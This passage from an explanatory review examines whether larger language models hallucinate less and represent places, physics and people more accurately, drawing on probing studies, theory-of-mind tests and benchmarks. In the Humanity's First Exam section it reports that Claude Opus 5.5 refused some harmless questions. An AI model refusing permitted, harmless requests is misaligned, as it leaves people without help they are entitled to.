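Here p_M is the model's probability and p_O is the oracle's. Averaging over the tokens the model might choose gives:

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

The first term on the right is large when the model differs from the oracle in general. The second, which Chakrabarti calls risk, is large when the difference varies a lot from token to token. Both shrink as models grow, but the first shrinks faster. Between 1.7 billion and 14 billion parameters, the share due to risk rose from 31% to 49%. Larger models differ less from the oracle on average, but their occasional differences are more extreme.

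Because a model chooses each token partly at random, it sometimes picks one of these bad candidates, and the rest of the answer then has to fit it. The model's uncertainty jumps at the first unsupported claim but falls by half within one token, while its disagreement with the oracle takes three to five tokens to fall by half. The model is then continuing confidently from a false premise, which makes later errors hard to catch with detectors that rely on its uncertainty. Semantic entropy, a common measure of that uncertainty, was about 30% lower on later errors than on the first one.

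To test whether risk causes the errors, Chakrabarti adjusted the probabilities while six of the models were writing, which reduced the variance of δ without changing its average. The adjustment removed between 35% and 74% of the unsupported claims after the first error. This is good evidence that many of those errors were avoidable. But the adjustment uses the probabilities that the oracle, a stronger model, assigns to each candidate token, so some of the improvement may come from the oracle's knowledge. It also requires running the oracle alongside the weaker model, and a developer who can do that could use the oracle instead.

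Accuracy may decline over an answer partly because writers usually put the best-known facts about a person first and the obscure ones later, and models learn from that writing. Later claims would then be harder to get right even if earlier errors had no effect. The fitted curve allows for differences between topics, but not for this difference between earlier and later claims in an answer.

The study also has other limitations. No one checked the claim labels by hand, and "unsupported" can include true statements for which Claude found no evidence. The models had at most 32 billion parameters and ran without step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not apply to the much larger systems most people use.

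### Long answers with sources

*HalluHard* (February 2026) tests more capable models with 950 opening questions about law, medicine, academic research and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test has to cite sources for its factual claims. An automated judge then looks up the sources and reads the full text where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, the judge instead marks a whole response as hallucinated if it contains an invented package or function.

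This is a strict standard, because a true statement with the wrong citation fails. The rates are therefore not the share of statements that are false. But they do allow comparisons between models in the same family:

| Family | Smallest or lightest | Middle | Largest or most capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (nano, mini, standard) | 85% | 76% | 72% |
| Claude 4.5 (Haiku, Sonnet, Opus) | 80% | 66% | 60% |
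| Gemini 3 (Flash, Pro) | 70% | – | 62% |

The more capable model did better in all three families, though the developers don't disclose the models' sizes or how else they differ. Size alone is not enough to do well, since Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the largest open-weight models, had a rate of 80%, about the same as Claude Haiku.

Most of the improvement was in law and programming. Between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5, the rate fell from 77% to 53% on legal questions but only from 95% to 93% on medical guidelines. Fan and colleagues point out that paper titles and function names appear in many places on the web, while a paper's details often appear only in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5's answers to research questions fit this account. It cited a source wrongly in 39% of its claims, but in 84% the source did not support the claim. With web search, those figures fell to 7% and 30%, a bigger improvement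 than any step between model sizes.

Outside programming, hallucination rates also tended to rise in later turns, and models repeated between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from their first replies. In programming the rate fell, apparently because follow-up questions were narrower and gave models fewer chances to make things up.

Claude 4.5 Haiku guessed less than the two larger Claude models on AA-Omniscience, yet it has the worst score of the three on *HalluHard*. Models are invited to decline any question on AA-Omniscience, whereas *HalluHard* asks for a detailed answer and scores only the claims in it. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained much more on short questions than in long answers. A model that rarely guesses on short questions may therefore still state things it doesn't know when asked for a full explanation.

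## Do larger models represent the world more accurately inside?

A model may answer wrongly even when its activations contain the right information, so testing its answers can't settle this question. OpenAI claimed that scaling gives models a more accurate world model, but it published no measurements of these world models. Other researchers have examined the activations of open-weight models and found that places and dates are easier to extract from larger ones. There is much less evidence that larger models combine such information into a coherent whole, partly because few tests of coherence have compared models of different sizes.

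### Reading a map from activations

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from language models. They collected three sets of place names, with about 40,000 from around the world, 30,000 from the United States and 20,000 from New York City. For time, they used historical figures, songs, films, books and newspaper headlines. They fed each name or headline to a model and recorded the model's activations at the last token.

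They then fitted a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Let A be a table with one row for each name and one column for each activation, and let Y list the true latitudes and longitudes. The fitting procedure chooses the weights W that minimize:

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the total squared error of the predictions. The second penalizes large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorize individual names; λ sets the penalty's strength. Gurnee and Tegmark tested each probe on names they had not used to fit it and scored it with R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

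This is a fairly clean test of size, because the three Llama-2 models are base models from one family, with no post-training to confuse the comparison. The last column is calculated from the others:

| What the probe predicts | 7B | 13B | 70B | Unexplained variation removed, 7B to 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 25% |
| Location of US places | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 32% |
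| Location of New York places | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 18% |
| Year a historical figure died | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 23% |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 46% |
| Date of headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 42% |

Every score rose with model size, least for places worldwide and most for headlines and New York, where most of the places are obscure. This fits the finding that larger models recall more rare facts. But the score for places worldwide started at 0.881, which left little room for improvement. The last column adjusts for this, and by that measure New York improved least. Even with the 70B model, the probe does not explain almost two thirds of the variation in where New York's places are.

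Gurnee and Tegmark also tested six models from the Pythia family, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Scores again rose with size, but they were well below Llama-2's. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the training data explains the gap, since Pythia's corpus had 300 billion tokens and Llama-2's had 2 trillion. The largest Pythia model has almost as many parameters as the smallest Llama-2 model, so parameter count alone can't explain the gap, but the two families also differ in ways other than size and training data.

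The scores for places worldwide are far above those that Barenholtz obtained from fixed word vectors, so the models' activations contain more than simple word associations. But the information is somewhat fragile. The probe did noticeably worse on the 70B model when ten random tokens came before each name.

### Countries the probe has never seen

A high score doesn't prove that the model contains a map. Suppose the model's activations record only which country a place is in. Because the probe is fitted to the true coordinates, it could learn where each country is and put every French town in the middle of France, even though the activations contain no information about where France is.

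To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark refitted the probe without any places from one country, then used it to locate them. They did the same with US states, New York boroughs, and periods of time. For each name, the error is the share of all names whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. Zero is perfect, and random predictions score 0.5.

| Group left out | 7B, included | 7B, left out | 70B, included | 70B, left out |
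|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.071 | 0.170 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US state | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York borough | 0.331 | 0.473 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Century (historical figures) | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Decade (songs, films and books) | 0.147 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Year (headlines) | 0.258 | 0.264 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Errors more than doubled for countries left out of the probe's training data, but they stayed far below 0.5. The probe usually placed such a country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence that the model has learned where places lie relative to one another, and that the probe converts those relative positions to latitude and longitude. They acknowledge that the model might instead represent a hierarchy of which places belong to which regions and continents.

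Model size made very little difference to the errors for unseen countries and states. It helped more with dates, and leaving out a whole period did little harm. The larger model therefore seems to have a better timeline but not a clearly better map of the world, even though it knows more about places. Gurnee and Tegmark expect further scaling to add detail at smaller scales, such as neighbourhoods within cities, and the New York scores offer some support for this.

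### Whether models use the information

To check whether a model uses its map, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes as expected.

Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons in Llama-2 7B whose activity closely followed dates or locations. They fixed one date neuron at different values while the model completed a sentence about when a famous song, film or book was written, and the predicted decade changed in all three cases. They also set a location neuron to zero while the model read Wikipedia. This made the word "Europe" about seven times less probable in a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe.

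So the 7B model uses some of this information. Gurnee and Tegmark did not repeat the interventions on the larger models, and better probe scores don't show that those models rely on their maps more than the 7B model does.

The best-known example of a network using an internal world model is Othello-GPT. Kenneth Li and colleagues changed the moves it predicted by editing its representation of the board, and Neel Nanda and colleagues later showed that a linear probe is enough to read the board from the network. Othello-GPT was never shown a board, so it must have learned the arrangement of the pieces because this helped it predict moves.

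Language models show something similar with imaginary objects. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya et al., 2025) tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Probes identified the relation almost perfectly. The team then added a direction, such as the one for "left", to the activations and asked the model where the object was. Its answer matched the added direction in 74% of 600 trials. The method always worked for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5% of the time for "behind".

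These results are weaker evidence of a spatial model than the title suggests. Tehenan and colleagues made the change just before the model answered, so it may simply have made the word "left" more likely, without changing any internal representation of where the object was. The geometry is also less consistent than it first appears. If the model represented space as we do, adding its directions for "above" and "right" should give its direction for "above and to the right". On average, such sums were off by only 6 degrees after the team reduced the activations to a few dimensions, but by 67 degrees in the full activations. The team repeated some of the probing on two smaller models and found similar patterns, but did not test whether the representation improves with size.

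### The same place by two routes

Vafa and colleagues scored their Manhattan taxi models on two requirements of a coherent map. It must treat a place the same way whatever route leads there, and it must distinguish places where different moves are possible.

For the consistency score, they took two routes to the same intersection with the same destination. They sampled continuations that the model allowed after one route and checked whether it also allowed them after the other, counting the pair as a failure if it rejected any. For the distinction score, they took two different situations and listed the shortest continuations possible in the first but not the second. The score is the share of these that the model accepted in the first and rejected in the second.

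They trained models on three kinds of route: the shortest path, the shortest path after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and aimless random walks. The last column shows how often a model still reached the destination by legal turns when each of its turns had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal one:

| Training routes | Parameters | Consistency | Distinction | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
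|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 89 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.5 billion | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 1.5 billion | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues trained both sizes of model on each kind of route, but reported only the size that better predicted unseen routes. The table therefore doesn't isolate the effect of size, though it shows that a model 17 times larger can have an equally incoherent map. The model trained on random walks did much better, probably because those walks include combinations of turns that a sensible driver would avoid. It also had the most training data, with 4.7 billion tokens compared with 1.7 billion for the traffic routes.

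Othello models show the same contrast. One trained on championship games scored 0.00 for consistency, while one trained on computer-generated games scored 0.98. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each model's moves, the championship model completed 5% of games legally and the other completed 97%. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so their games reveal less about the rules. A developer who wants a coherent world model may therefore gain more from varied data than from a larger network.

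Vafa and colleagues also gave chatbots logic puzzles about three people in three seats, and these results allow a comparison within one model family. Llama-3 70B solved 98% of the puzzles and Llama-3 8B solved 85%. The larger model was also much better at telling different situations apart, scoring 0.57 against 0.23. But it was hardly better at recognizing that two sets of clues left the same seating plans open. Its score on this measure, called consistency, was 0.25 against 0.18, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but scored only 0.21 for consistency.

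Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 is weak evidence that larger models are more consistent. Its consistency score rises from 0.21 with 72 billion parameters to 0.53 with 110 billion, but the second figure is doubtful because Vafa and colleagues write that no model scored above 0.40. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### Orbits without gravity

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which let him predict where they would go. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to much else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) asked whether a model that predicts orbits would also learn the law behind them.

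A 109-million-parameter model trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens, predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. To see what it had learned, researchers fine-tuned it on small amounts of data about a related quantity. A physicist who knows Newton's law needs only a few measurements to work out the forces in a new solar system, and a model that has learned the law should also extrapolate well from a few examples.

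After seeing 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. The team then gave it more data and searched for a formula to describe its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five groups of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The task was possible, because the search found Newton's law all five times when applied to a simple predictor that used the true masses, positions and velocities.

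The same paper reports that networks trained on Othello often reconstructed the wrong board but the right set of legal moves. They had apparently learned just enough about the board to predict the next move. Even this partial knowledge was useful. A model fine-tuned to judge which player had more pieces was right 96% of the time with earlier training on Othello and 75% without.

Vafa and colleagues did not vary the size of the orbit model, but they ran a small test on three much larger systems, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each one 10 of the 450 force values for a solar system and asked it to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. However, the researchers did not tell the systems that the values were forces, so the test partly measured whether they could recognize when Newton's law applies. Chatbots can learn the law itself from any physics textbook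 in their training data.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the orbit model's failure to its design rather than its size. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Such a model starts training with no information about which bins are next to each other, so it must learn the layout of space from data. Liu's team found that a probe could recover the bins' positions from the trained model with an R² of only 0.86, too imprecise for calculating distances and forces. In smaller experiments, using fewer bins or more data improved the learned layout. Widening the vectors that represent the bins beyond about eight numbers each hardly helped.

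Liu's team then gave new models the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The result depended on how many past positions the model could use. With 100, probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two, probes recovered the forces better than the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.999 for the forces. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they show both where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

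The model that fitted ellipses made better predictions, especially over long periods. This counts against the view that lower prediction error leads to deeper understanding, because the model with the lower error had learned the less general description of the world. Ellipses and the force law both describe planetary motion correctly, but Liu and colleagues suspect that only a model that had learned the force law would predict well in situations unlike its training data.

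### Do larger models converge on the same picture?

If larger models represent the same world more accurately, their representations should also become more alike. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that this is happening, and called the idea the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarizes it as the claim that models approach an ideal representation of the world's statistical structure as they grow and improve, even if they have different designs or learn from different kinds of data. Researchers can test this by showing photographs to a vision model and matching captions to a language model. If the models' representations are alike, photographs that are close together in the vision model's activations should have captions that are close together in the language model's.

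*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that size can make models look more alike than they are. Some measures compare the overall arrangement of all the items. For n items and activations with d dimensions, two unrelated models score roughly d/n by chance, so wider models seem more similar. Deeper models do too, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 80-layer models have 6,400, so their best match is more likely to be high by chance.

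Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items, so that a photograph of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge. They repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, many times on shuffled data and counted only similarity above the level chance produced. Most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement then disappeared. Models still agreed on which items were near neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. Neighbour comparisons are less vulnerable to the problem because their chance score doesn't depend on width. With 1,000 items and ten neighbours each, the chance score is about 1%.

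Later work supports this narrower result. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) tested dozens of vision and language models. After the correction, larger models still agreed more about which items are neighbours, but most of the growth in a common measure of overall similarity disappeared. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) draws the same distinction between shared relationships and shared distances. Larger models therefore seem to agree more about which things are alike, but the evidence that they share a single representation of the world is weak.

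Models can also agree without being accurate, like two students who copied from the same faulty textbook. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that similar internal structures may reflect a shared spurious correlation rather than reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the models are supposed to be converging to.

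In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues proposed a more pessimistic view, the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. They compared small networks that each draw a single picture. Some had evolved through an open-ended search, and others were trained by the standard method to draw the same pictures. The outputs matched, but the trained networks were much more disorganized inside and split what should have been one concept into unconnected pieces. Kumar and colleagues argued that large models could have the same fault, and that better performance need not mean better internal representations.

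This experiment does not show that large language models are fractured, because networks that draw one picture are very different from language models. The orbit model is more like a language model, and it used a different law of gravity for each group of solar systems, as the hypothesis would predict. The two hypotheses are partly compatible, since models could increasingly agree on which things are similar and still use different rules in different cases to predict how those things behave.

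### Everyday understanding

A model that represents ordinary situations accurately should be able to answer simple questions about them reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, in which details such as names or layout change but the task stays the same. People answered the original question from each group correctly 91% of the time.

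Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, chose questions that had caused at least one leading model to fail, so the scores understate how well models handle simple questions in general. They tested 18 models. Their main measure is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a group right on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in total:

| Developer | Model | Correct on one attempt | All 16 correct |
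|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 84% | 42% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92% | 68% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 63% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 74% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 97% | 86% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 96% | 81% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | 75% | 26% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 97% | 87% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98% | 92% |

More capable models were generally more reliable within each developer's range, and the smallest were far behind. However, Neon did better than Carbon, Google's flagship, though the difference could be due to chance. Opus also did worse than Sonnet, largely because it refused some harmless questions. Since the models' sizes aren't public, the pattern is only suggestive evidence about scale.

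About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, such as miscounting overlapping objects. These errors are better evidence about vision than about knowledge of the world. The nine best models got all 16 answers right in 83% to 97% of the text-only question groups.

Some of the other errors are more relevant to understanding. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model responded to a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed. When one of the 12 best models made mistakes in a group, it usually made them on only one of the four questions. A model that lacked the underlying concept should have had trouble with the others too. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variation, but nearly all their answers to the other three questions were correct.

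A model can also become more reliable without more pretraining. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right in 35% of groups at low reasoning effort and in 68% at its highest. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 55% to 98%, but its score on visual tasks only from 67% to 70%. Differences between models' scores on this exam therefore reflect their reasoning and visual perception as well as what they learned in pretraining.

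## Do larger models form more accurate pictures of people?

A chatbot needs some idea of its user, and often of other people the user asks about. Researchers have tested three abilities that this involves: working out what someone believes or wants, working out who a user is, and predicting how people will behave. Larger models usually do better at all three, but only a few studies separate the effect of pretraining from that of later training. These abilities differ from recalling facts about well-known people, which PersonQA tests, because a model can know a politician's birthday without noticing that a user has misunderstood something.

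### What someone else believes

Psychologists call the ability to infer what other people believe, want and feel "theory of mind". They often test it with false-belief tasks, which are stories about someone who is mistaken. In one, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag and reads the label without looking inside. Anyone following the story knows that the bag contains popcorn and that Sam will expect chocolate.

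*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) tested 11 language models on 40 tasks of this kind. Each task had eight versions. Four were the false-belief story and three controls in which the character's belief was true, for instance because Sam looked in the bag. The other four were the same stories with the popcorn and chocolate swapped. For each version, a model had to say what was really in the bag and what the character would think, so it needed 16 correct answers to solve one task.

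| Model | Parameters | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Five early GPT models | Up to 6.7 billion | 0% |
| GPT-3-davinci-002 (January 2022) | 175 billion | 5% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 (November 2022) | 175 billion | 20% |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) | 175 billion | 20% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Not public | 75% |

GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-old children had in earlier studies. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of learning language, which is full of stories about people with different beliefs. But the table doesn't show that size was responsible. Scores for the three models with 175 billion parameters (an outside estimate) ranged from 5% to 20%, so something besides size must have mattered. GPT-4 differed from them in its data and post-training as well as size.

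*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) found that small changes to the stories could reverse the results. It tested GPT-3.5, which had done best in the first version of Kosinski's study. When the bag was made of transparent plastic, the model still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability of completing "She believes that the bag is full of". The probability was 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. The model predicted that Mark would also think the cat was in the basket.

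Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than the average score. If a machine answers 100 simple multiplication questions correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorized answers rather than learned to multiply. Kosinski replied that a few failures don't show how often a model fails, and that a model might get the transparent bag wrong because it doesn't understand transparency. He also revised the stories and added the true-belief controls, which cut GPT-3-davinci-003's score from 90% to 20%, but GPT-4's only from 95% to 75%. So the older model had mostly been exploiting patterns in the stories, while GPT-4 relied on them much less.

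People also find some of the altered stories difficult. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) confirmed that GPT models did poorly on alterations like Ullman's, but the 757 people they tested failed on half of them too. So a model's failure on one of these stories is weaker evidence against theory of mind than it first seems.

The same team compared three chatbots with people on a wider set of tests. All three chatbots got nearly everything right on the standard false-belief stories, as people did. GPT-4 did better than people at recognizing irony and hints, but worse at recognizing a faux pas. In one story, Lisa calls her friend Jill's curtains horrible, not realizing that Jill has just bought them. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually answered that the story didn't make this clear. When the researchers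 asked instead whether Lisa more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time. It could therefore make the inference, but usually didn't commit to it when asked the first question.

Llama-2 70B, otherwise the weakest of the three, beat people on the faux pas test. Follow-up tests suggested that it simply tended to assume characters didn't know things. Strachan and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so their results can't isolate what pretraining contributed, but they do show that a model's willingness to commit to an answer can change its score a great deal.

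### Separating size from later training

Open-weight models are better suited to this question because researchers can test them before and after post-training. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 of them from five families, including base models and versions trained to follow instructions. The models completed 192 short passages in which one character moves an object, either in front of another character or while that character is away. Each passage ended with an unfinished sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". A model passed if it gave the higher probability to the place where John should expect the book to be.

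Models with ten times as many parameters were right about 8 percentage points more often, but neither instruction tuning nor the number of training tokens had a clear effect of its own. Average accuracy was 56%, where guessing would give 50%. The best models, which were versions of OLMo 2 13B including the base model, reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. The larger OLMo 2 32B did worse, and size, training data and tuning together accounted for only 44% of the variation in accuracy.

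This is reasonable evidence that size helps independently of post-training, although models in different families also differ in ways the analysis didn't include. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) gave the same passages to copies of OLMo 2 and Pythia models saved at different points in pretraining. The Pythia models, which were trained on about a tenth as much text as the OLMo 2 models, stayed at chance whatever their size. The smallest OLMo 2 model did not benefit from the extra text. Only the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models improved, and not until late in pretraining.

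Size and data therefore seem to help only together. Trott and colleagues could have missed this because they estimated a separate effect for each.

The larger models' performance depended on wording. After the first and main stage of pretraining, both the 7-billion and the 13-billion-parameter models did better than chance on false beliefs when the passage ended with a verb such as "thinks". When the verb was "looks for", they did worse than chance, usually predicting that the character would look where the object really was. The word "thinks" also made the 13-billion-parameter model more likely to attribute a false belief to a character who had seen the object being moved. Trott and colleagues found that people show this bias about as strongly as language models do.

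Rivière and colleagues also asked about the character who had moved the object and so must know where it is. The 13-billion-parameter model's answers depended on whether the other character had seen the move, which should have made no difference. The model had most of the right information but used it inconsistently, like the taxi models, which allowed different turns at the same intersection depending on the route taken there.

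Post-training made the 13-billion-parameter model markedly better at handling false beliefs when the passage didn't use a verb like "thinks", the case that most requires tracking the character's mind. Its accuracy hardly changed when the passage did use such a verb. An earlier comparison by van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) covered 11 base and instruction-tuned models. The tuned GPT models did best and often outscored children aged 7 to 10. Large-scale pretraining appears to supply much of the ability, and later training makes a model use it more reliably.

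### Newer tests and a possible mechanism

More recent models do better on false-belief stories, but larger models still don't consistently outscore smaller ones. On the false-belief stories in *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark that tests how explicitly models can represent characters' beliefs, Qwen3 scored 51.1 with 8 billion parameters and 51.4 with 32 billion. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, scored 85.8, and Mistral-Large, with 123 billion, scored 80.3. GPT-5 scored 88.9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 96.3. Training clearly matters a lot, though the results don't separate pretraining from post-training. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), which tested reasoning models on both standard and altered stories, found that step-by-step reasoning helps too.

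Answering questions about a story may also be easier than using the same understanding in an interaction. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models play roles and state their character's thoughts before speaking. Even strong models did worse than people, especially on false beliefs. The survey also describes an experiment with Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two players want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. GPT-4 could explain that the players should take turns, but it didn't take turns when it played.

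A correct answer to a false-belief story doesn't show how the model reached it. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) called for tests of simpler explanations, such as learned associations, in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a reply to the published version of Kosinski's study. Psychologists who study animals have long had to rule out such explanations.

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines the internals of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with some further tests on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. It identifies a group of attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. These heads respond to a character's outdated belief, but also to an outdated photograph, which involves no mental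 state.

So the model had learned something more general than a set of familiar stories, but it may not be specific to people, since the same skill would let the model recognize that an old map is wrong. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model has other mechanisms just for beliefs, and they didn't examine how the one they found changes with scale.

### Who the user is

People reveal a lot about themselves without meaning to. Someone who complains online about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn" is probably in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) used 520 Reddit profiles to test whether nine language models could infer eight personal attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income.

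Llama-2 7B inferred Reddit users' personal details correctly 51% of the time, Llama-2 70B 66%, and GPT-4 85.5%. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 98% for sex to 63% for income. The users had not supplied these details, so researchers read each profile and judged the right answers themselves. The scores therefore measure how closely a model agrees with a careful human reader. They are probably a fair approximation of the models' true accuracy, because two researchers who labelled the same profiles agreed more than 90% of the time.

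Another test used tweets by authors whose gender was known. GPT-4 identified the gender correctly for 90% of authors, compared with 82% on a similar set for the best system in a 2018 competition, which was trained for this task.

Size probably explains much of the gap between the two Llama-2 models, because they belong to the same family. But Staab and colleagues did not compare base models with post-trained ones, and GPT-4 differs from Llama-2 in many ways besides size.

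Part of the improvement may come from recalling facts better. The researchers rated each inference from 1 to 5 for difficulty. At level 3, a person had to reason but didn't need to look anything up, while level 4 often required a web search but less reasoning. GPT-4 did better at level 4 (84%) than at level 3 (78%). A model can locate a commuter who mentions hook turns by recalling which city has them, which takes no special insight into people. Even after commercial software had removed every place name it could detect, GPT-4 identified 55% of locations, down from 86%, using clues such as regional slang.

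These models had been asked to profile someone, but a chatbot may also form a picture of its user without being asked. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such a picture in the chat version of Llama-2 13B. They had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users of different ages, genders, education levels and social classes, then trained probes to identify these attributes from the chatbot's activations. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate on held-out conversations.

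The chatbot also used the information. The team altered its activations to represent a different kind of user, then asked questions whose answers might depend on who was asking, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 judged the answers and could match them to the intended users in 93% to 100% of cases. In one case, the chatbot had originally suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's social class to low, it stated that there were no direct flights. A model's picture of the user can therefore cause it to make a false statement even when it has the correct information.

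The probes were much less accurate with real people. In a study with 19 volunteers, they were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns of conversation. Always guessing "an adult woman with a college education" would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all the volunteers had degrees, most were under 35, and 11 were women. Across all turns, the probes were less accurate for women (59%) than for men (70%). The probe misclassified one man as a woman, and the chatbot suggested dresses when he asked what to wear to a party.

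This chatbot had a picture of its user that affected its answers, but the picture was often wrong and partly built on stereotypes. Chen and colleagues studied only one model, after post-training, so their experiment can't show whether larger models form more accurate pictures.

### How people will behave

Predicting people's behaviour is useful because surveys and experiments are expensive. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets from surveys, economic games, moral dilemmas and personality tests, with participants from more than 130 countries. For each question, a model had to predict what share of people chose each answer. One question asked participants whether they would divert a train that is about to kill five people onto a track where it would kill two.

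The score compares the model's error with that of a guess that splits people evenly between the options:

score = 100 × (1 − model's error / even guess's error)

The error is the share of people the prediction assigns to the wrong answer. Suppose 80% of people would divert the train and 20% would not. A prediction of 70% and 30% is off by 10 points, while an even guess is off by 30, so the model scores 67. A perfect prediction scores 100, and anything worse than an even guess scores below zero. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the even guess's average error over a whole dataset, because an even guess has zero error on a question that splits people exactly in half.

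The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most of the others scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. Models predicted people's survey opinions better than their choices in gambles and moral dilemmas, and often did worse than a uniform guess when predicting answers to tests of conspiracy beliefs or manipulativeness.

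Scores rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of size, among both base models and instruction-tuned ones. Because the team tested base models of several sizes from the same family, this is one of the few results in which size is largely separate from post-training. But the gain from size alone was small:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.3 | 23.8 |
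| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |

More than doubling the size of the base model added 1 point, while tuning the smaller model added more than 11. Some of that difference may come from how the researchers measured predictions. They used the probabilities of the answer options for the base models but asked the tuned models to state percentages. But in the OLMo 2 family, the base models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters did better than their tuned versions.

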